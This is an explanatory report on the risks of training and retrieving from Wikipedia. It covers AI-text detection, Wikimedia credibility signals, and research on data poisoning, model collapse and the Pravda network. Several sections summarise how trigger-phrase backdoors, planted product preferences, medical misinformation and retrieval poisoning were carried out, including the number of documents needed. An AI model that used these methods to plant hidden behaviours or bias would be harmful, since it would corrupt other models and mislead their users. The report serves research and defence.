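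AI-text detectors make too many mistakes to run on every article. Suppose AI wrote 1 percent of the 7.27 million English Wikipedia articles, and a detector catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag about 58,000 AI-written articles and 72,000 human-written ones. If a builder removed every flagged article, more than half of those removed would be human-written.

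The same detector does much better on new articles, where AI-generated text is more common. If AI wrote 15 percent of 10,000 new articles, the detector would correctly flag 1,200 and wrongly flag 85. A builder should therefore use the revision history to find text added since late 2022 and screen only that. This takes more work, and detectors that do badly outside English would be little help with other language editions. Screening for AI-generated text also would not catch promotional text written by people.

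An old snapshot avoids nearly all chatbot text without a detector. The March 2023 copy in Olmo 3, for example, dates from only four months after ChatGPT's release. But it covers nothing that happened later, and it still contains promotional text that editors have since removed. Using an old snapshot affects small languages the most. The Nawat edition became official only in January 2026, so a 2022 snapshot of Wikipedia would not include it.

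Builders could avoid some of these losses by applying later deletions and corrections to an old snapshot. This approach would suit a corpus for history or basic science better than one for answering questions about companies, whose products and owners change.

### Wikimedia Enterprise's quality signals

Wikimedia Enterprise's paid feed provides "credibility signals" that plain-text dumps leave out. These include maintenance tags, page protection, the number of people watching an article, and the experience and user rights of its latest editor. A builder could use them to treat a lightly watched article about a company more cautiously than an article on photosynthesis.

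These signals can mislead builders. In the feed's own example, an editor with 1,632 edits changed the article on the 2024 Olympics, and the revert-risk model gave a 72 percent chance that someone would undo the edit. The edit summary described an attempt to simplify one table cell. A builder who rejected every edit with a score that high could lose many harmless ones. The editor data also cover only the person who made the latest revision. If a trusted volunteer fixes a comma in the article on the water-filter firm, the feed shows that volunteer's record, even though the founder wrote the sentence that matters.

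Two further scores, described in Wikimedia Enterprise's *Parsing Wikipedia References with Quality Scoring Models*, concern references. "Reference need" indicates how much of an article lacks necessary citations, and "reference risk" estimates how unreliable its sources are, based partly on how long citations to a website tend to survive on Wikipedia. In a random sample of English articles, the average reference-need score fell from about 0.59 in 2010 to 0.39 in 2020, which suggests that citations became more complete.

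The founder's sentence would do well on both scores because it has a citation and the trade magazine is a real publication. Neither score measures whether the magazine supports the claim. The feed supplies machine-readable citations linked to paragraphs, so a builder could have a language model open the sources and check the claims against them. This would be the most useful test for both promotion and AI-generated text, but it would be expensive across millions of articles, and many sources are offline or behind paywalls.

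Builders also need to know which sources to distrust. Wikipedia's list of rated sources is hard for software to read, and the English version covers only a few hundred websites. WikiCred's *WikiSignals.org* describes a site for Wikipedia's editors that gathers reliability ratings, traffic ranks and registration dates for more than 70,000 websites. A builder could use the registration dates to find references to news sites only a few months old, though some will be honest new publications.

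Coverage is again worst for the languages that most need help. Some credibility signals are missing in some languages, and the feed's structured snapshots, still in an early test version, cover only English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. A builder working on Scots or Tumbuka can request structured articles one at a time but can't download them in bulk.

According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals*, the signals are not filters, rankings or judgements of whether content is accurate. The builder has to choose the thresholds and accept the losses.

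### Crediting Wikipedia

Wikimedia has also published an attribution framework, a set of recommendations for crediting its content in search results, AI assistants, apps and other products. Credit could help someone correct a bad sentence, though it doesn't remove the sentence from a corpus. A reader who follows a chatbot's link to the Wikipedia article can see any warning banner and fix the text.

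This works best with retrieval, because the chatbot's software can identify the page it just fetched. When a model answers from its training instead, the answer may draw on thousands of documents, and tracing which ones influenced it is still a research problem, as the Common Pile's builders note. Companies are also free to ignore the framework, though Wikipedia's licence requires credit when they republish its text.

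## What planted and synthetic text does to trained models

A bad sentence that gets past a corpus builder's checks may still have no effect, because the model also trains on billions of other sentences. Researchers have studied three kinds of harm. A model can learn a hidden behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers. It can learn a false or flattering claim, which then affects anyone who asks about the subject. It can also lose quality and variety because too much of its training text came from other models. These harms require very different amounts of text, and an experiment on one is weak evidence about the others, though people often discuss them as one danger. A chatbot can also retrieve a live page and pass its content on to users without any training on it.

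### Hidden behaviours set off by a phrase

Researchers used to measure data poisoning as a share of the corpus, which implied that larger models, with more training text, were harder to attack. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and gave the larger models proportionally more ordinary text. Each model's training text also included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

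With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of all four sizes produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The count matters more than the share, probably because the trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, so more clean text does little to change what the model has learned about it.

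The researchers chose gibberish, a simple behaviour, because it is easy to measure. They did not test whether it survives post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In a related test, a model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and more training on clean text gradually weakened this behaviour. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

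*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether several planted behaviours survive post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Producing gibberish in response to a trigger survived even when the planted text was 0.001 percent of the pre-training data. A trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety after post-training.

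Neither team planted anything on Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could do so by altering 6.5 percent of Wikipedia just before a snapshot, which would give the attacker control of up to 0.27 percent of a corpus that drew 4.3 percent of its text from Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up only 0.04 percent of Olmo 3's corpus, so the same attack would reach 0.0026 percent of it. If 250 documents are enough for an attack, Wikipedia's share of the corpus matters less, but Wikipedia's filters and patrollers remove gibberish faster than most other damage. Anthropic also considers getting text into the corpus the attacker's main difficulty.

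### Planted claims and preferences

The founder of the water-filter firm wants every user who asks about filters to hear that her firm is the best, so she has no use for a trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of influence with 50 pairs of products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Nile or the Yangtze is longer. The planted documents made up 0.1 percent of the training text and always favoured one product or the wrong answer. After post-training, the models still leaned towards the planted answers on questions that weren't in the training text.

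In a newer experiment, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that much less of the effect lasts. For *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, they planted praise for Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. An unbiased model would do so about half the time. The results are for their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters.

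| Planted share of training text | Favoured brand preferred before post-training | Favoured brand preferred after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The planted text shifted the model by 11 to 19 percentage points, but only 2 or 3 points remained after post-training. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, 7 of 19 points remained at the highest dose.

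The documents behind these figures imitated a conversation between a user and an assistant. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels, the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by about as much at first, but none of the shift remained after post-training. An encyclopedia article has no speaker labels either, so this version is closer to the founder's sentence. Zhang and colleagues used larger models and a longer post-training process, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But the newer results give reason to doubt that a little praise in an article would noticeably change a finished chatbot.

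Rewriting the corpus with a language model, as some builders do, gives limited protection. Graf and colleagues found that it removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. They also estimated that reader comments planted across the web could reach 0.13 percent of the crawled documents in a corpus like Olmo 3's. Wikipedia accounts for 0.067 percent of that corpus's documents, so a promoter could try to influence a model through comments on other sites instead of through Wikipedia.

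False medical claims could do more damage than a preference for a car brand. Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used training corpus. Replacing as little as 0.001 percent of the training data with medical misinformation significantly raised the risk of harmful output, according to NYU Langone, the research team's hospital system. Common medical benchmarks did not reveal which models had trained on the false text. A program that checked the models' output against a database of medical relationships caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. The Pile includes Wikipedia articles, but the experiment did not test edits that had to get past Wikipedia's editors.

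### Why obscure subjects are easier to distort

Suppose ten documents in a corpus make a false claim about a company. If the company is a multinational that 10,000 other documents describe, the false ones are about 0.1 percent of the documents about it. If it is a water-filter firm that only ten other documents mention, they are half. Training on each document pushes the model towards that document's version, true or false, so the balance between them matters.

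Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, varied this balance between true and false text while giving models further training. When false versions made up 50 to 100 percent of the text about a fact, more than 55 percent of the answers changed from correct to false, while overall performance held up. Across the whole web, that ratio would be easy to reach for facts about a firm with one newspaper profile, but very hard for a fact as widely documented as the capital of France.

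Most subjects, like a regional manufacturer and unlike France, appear rarely in training text. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review research on such rare facts, which models tend to lose or distort. They also say that common evaluation methods obscure these failures. A developer is therefore unlikely to notice that a model is wrong about the manufacturer.

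Rarity is also a disadvantage for the promoter, because a model trained on a sentence only once or twice may not learn it at all. The founder would need other sites to copy her claim, and deduplication may remove some of the copies. None of these experiments compared the effects of planting the same claim about a famous subject and an obscure one. The conclusion that obscure Wikipedia articles are the more dangerous route into a model is an inference from how training works and from the tests of different ratios.

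### What a false claim leaves behind

A model that has learned a false claim may not act on it consistently. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several countries' capitals, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital 96 to 100 percent of the time. The researchers then used each model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions to choose the capital from eight cities. Training on the false statements raised the rate of choosing the planted city by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, compared with models trained on true statements. It also led to other wrong choices, because a mixture of true and false answers could point to a third city.

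They also trained a model on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The figure was actually 183 people facing legal action over various fire offences, of whom police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. After training on the posts, 15 of the model's 36 answers asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a developer searching for that number would have missed the other eight.

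In a further test, passages that gave the correct count of 24 but used the words "arrests for arson" produced the false story in 58 percent of answers. Passages that gave the count as 183 but described the charges correctly never produced it. The founder's boast contains no number, so a model could learn only its wording.

Retraining a model on correct facts can also repair less than it seems to. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a model was trained on text in which false capitals had replaced the true ones. After more training on the true capitals, it preferred the right answer in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons, yet it chose the right city only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had never trained on the false capitals scored 88.4 percent after the same extra training. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they usually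 would on the web, the corrected model scored 82.7 percent. The severe failure therefore seems to require unusual conditions, and the evidence for it comes from one model and three runs.

### How repeated sampling loses rare subjects

Model collapse can happen without false claims or an attacker. A model writes text by sampling from what it has learned, and a sample can leave out something rare. If the next model trains only on that sample, it cannot recover what is missing.

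Take a corpus of one million sentences, of which exactly one mentions the water-filter firm. Suppose a perfect model generates a million new sentences, each with a one-in-a-million chance of mentioning the firm. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

If the firm does appear, the next model starts from the number of times it appeared. Repeating this process for each new model gives the chance that the firm has disappeared by that point.

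| Mentions in the original text | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 5 | Gone after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 0.2% | 3% |

The model makes no mistakes in this example, and the average number of mentions never changes. A firm with one mention survives ten generations in 16 percent of cases, and when it does, it has about six mentions on average. Repeated sampling therefore erases most rare subjects and exaggerates a few. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that the number of generations it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original corpus.

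### Replacing human text or adding to it

In the best-known demonstration, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement collection, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 20 to 28 on real text. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original articles in each round, the damage was minor.

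Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that nobody deletes the old internet each time a new model comes out. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), they compared replacing the original data with keeping it and adding each generation's output. Their small language models got worse under replacement but not under accumulation. They also proved a result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If E is the error after training on the original data, then after n rounds

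error with replacement = n × E

error with accumulation ≤ (π²/6) × E ≈ 1.64 × E

Replacing the data each round makes the error ten times as large after ten rounds, while accumulating data raises it by less than two-thirds, no matter how many rounds there are. However, the "real" text in the language-model test was children's stories written by OpenAI's models, so the test shows the value of keeping the original data, but not that human writing has some special quality.

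Later work has narrowed the disagreement. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, in a simple statistical model, collapse is unavoidable if synthetic data completely replaces real data, but finds that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also describes collapse as inevitable with purely synthetic data and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable.

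By contrast, *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Both results can be true because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next, while the proof concerns whether errors keep shrinking as the corpus grows. A model could stop improving at a mediocre level without deteriorating. The proof also applies to simplified models that can't tell good synthetic text from bad, whereas corpus builders select and filter it.

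In practice, models train on text from many other models, not only their own predecessors. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that there has been little research on the long-term effects.

The English Wikipedia is much closer to accumulation than to replacement. Old snapshots preserve the text from before chatbots, and AI-generated text seems to make up a small part of the existing articles. Collapse is a more realistic worry for a small language whose edition consists mostly of machine translations, because there may be little human text to keep. None of this research addresses whether a particular AI-written article is accurate, and an article that invents a river's length adds a false claim even to a corpus with plenty of human text.

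### When AI rewrites the reference text

AI-generated text can also distort tests and answers without changing any model. When Huang and colleagues put machine translations into a translation benchmark, scores mostly rose and two programs swapped places in the French rankings.

The same researchers tested whether AI rewriting makes text less useful for retrieval. They had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash revise news articles from 2020 to 2024, then asked chatbots more than 1,800 multiple-choice questions about the news. For each question, the chatbots received the three passages that matched it best. Accuracy often exceeded 80 percent with the original articles. It changed little when GPT-4o mini had revised them but clearly fell when Gemini had.

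In one case, the original article reported that French President Emmanuel Macron had questioned how Ukraine was supposed to protect Kharkiv. The revision merged his statement with Britain's position, and a chatbot that read it named the wrong country, even though no one had planted anything false. A newer model, Gemini 3, did less damage when it revised the articles, so this risk may shrink as models improve.

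The translation test used Wikipedia sentences, but the retrieval test used articles from Wikinews, a sister site. The retrieval result probably extends to Wikipedia articles that editors polish with a chatbot, since those articles also depend on details of who did what. But Wikipedia often repeats a fact in several places, so a chatbot might recover it more easily.

### From a live page to an answer

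When a model retrieves text to answer a question, a planted sentence can affect the answer without surviving until a training snapshot or competing with billions of other sentences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the system's accuracy depends on the security of the text it searches. The software looks for passages similar in meaning to the question, so a planted passage that turns up for one wording will usually turn up for others. The paper cites detectors that examine a model's internal activity and catch about 98 percent of answers based on planted text, with a false-positive rate below 2 percent. If planted text is rare, most of their alarms could still be false.

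Obscure subjects are vulnerable here too. *ADMIT* (2025) tested planted evidence against AI fact-checkers. The planted evidence succeeded 52 percent of the time when the model's own knowledge agreed with the genuine sources the system retrieved, and 75 percent when they conflicted. A model with no knowledge of the water-filter firm has little basis for rejecting claims on the firm's page.

Repetition can make planted text more convincing, because several articles making the same claim can look like independent confirmation even when one person wrote them all. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested three AI forecasters that read news before estimating the probability of an event, on 500 questions with known outcomes. Fabricated articles could shift their forecasts by large amounts, and with confidence, even though the attacker had no access to the model or the search software.

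None of these experiments used Wikipedia edits. A chatbot might give more weight to a Wikipedia article than to an unknown news site, which would strengthen the effect of planted text. However, Wikipedia's editors can remove that text, unlike text on a site the attacker owns.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the largest known real-world case that resembles these experiments. It consists of well over a hundred websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because few people seemed to visit the sites, the group suspected that they were meant to feed web crawlers and, through them, language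 models.

In March 2025, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst reported about 1,900 links to the network's sites on nearly 1,700 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, most of them in the Russian and Ukrainian editions. Such links can make a site look more credible and can bring its pages into a corpus that includes Wikipedia's sources.

Audits disagree about how often chatbots repeat the network's claims. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread. It reported in March 2025 that about 33 percent of the answers repeated the claims. In August 2025 Maxim Alyukov and colleagues published a smaller audit of four chatbots in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They found that 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to the network's sites, usually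 with a warning that the source was disputed.

Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways, one of which imitated a person trying to produce disinformation, so its 33 percent is not the rate an ordinary user would see. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited the network mainly on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. They attributed this to a shortage of good sources rather than successful manipulation of the models. Their sample was small, and chatbots have changed a lot since, but the explanation fits the experiments in which planted text worked best on subjects where the model had the least information.

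Neither audit can show how the network affected the models' training. A chatbot that cites one of the network's pages has probably just retrieved it, and one that repeats a claim without a citation could have learned it from Russian state media, which published many of the same stories first. The audits also don't isolate the effect of the Wikipedia links. Researchers could ask a chatbot the same questions before and after editors removed those links, but the chatbot might still find the network's articles through an ordinary web search.
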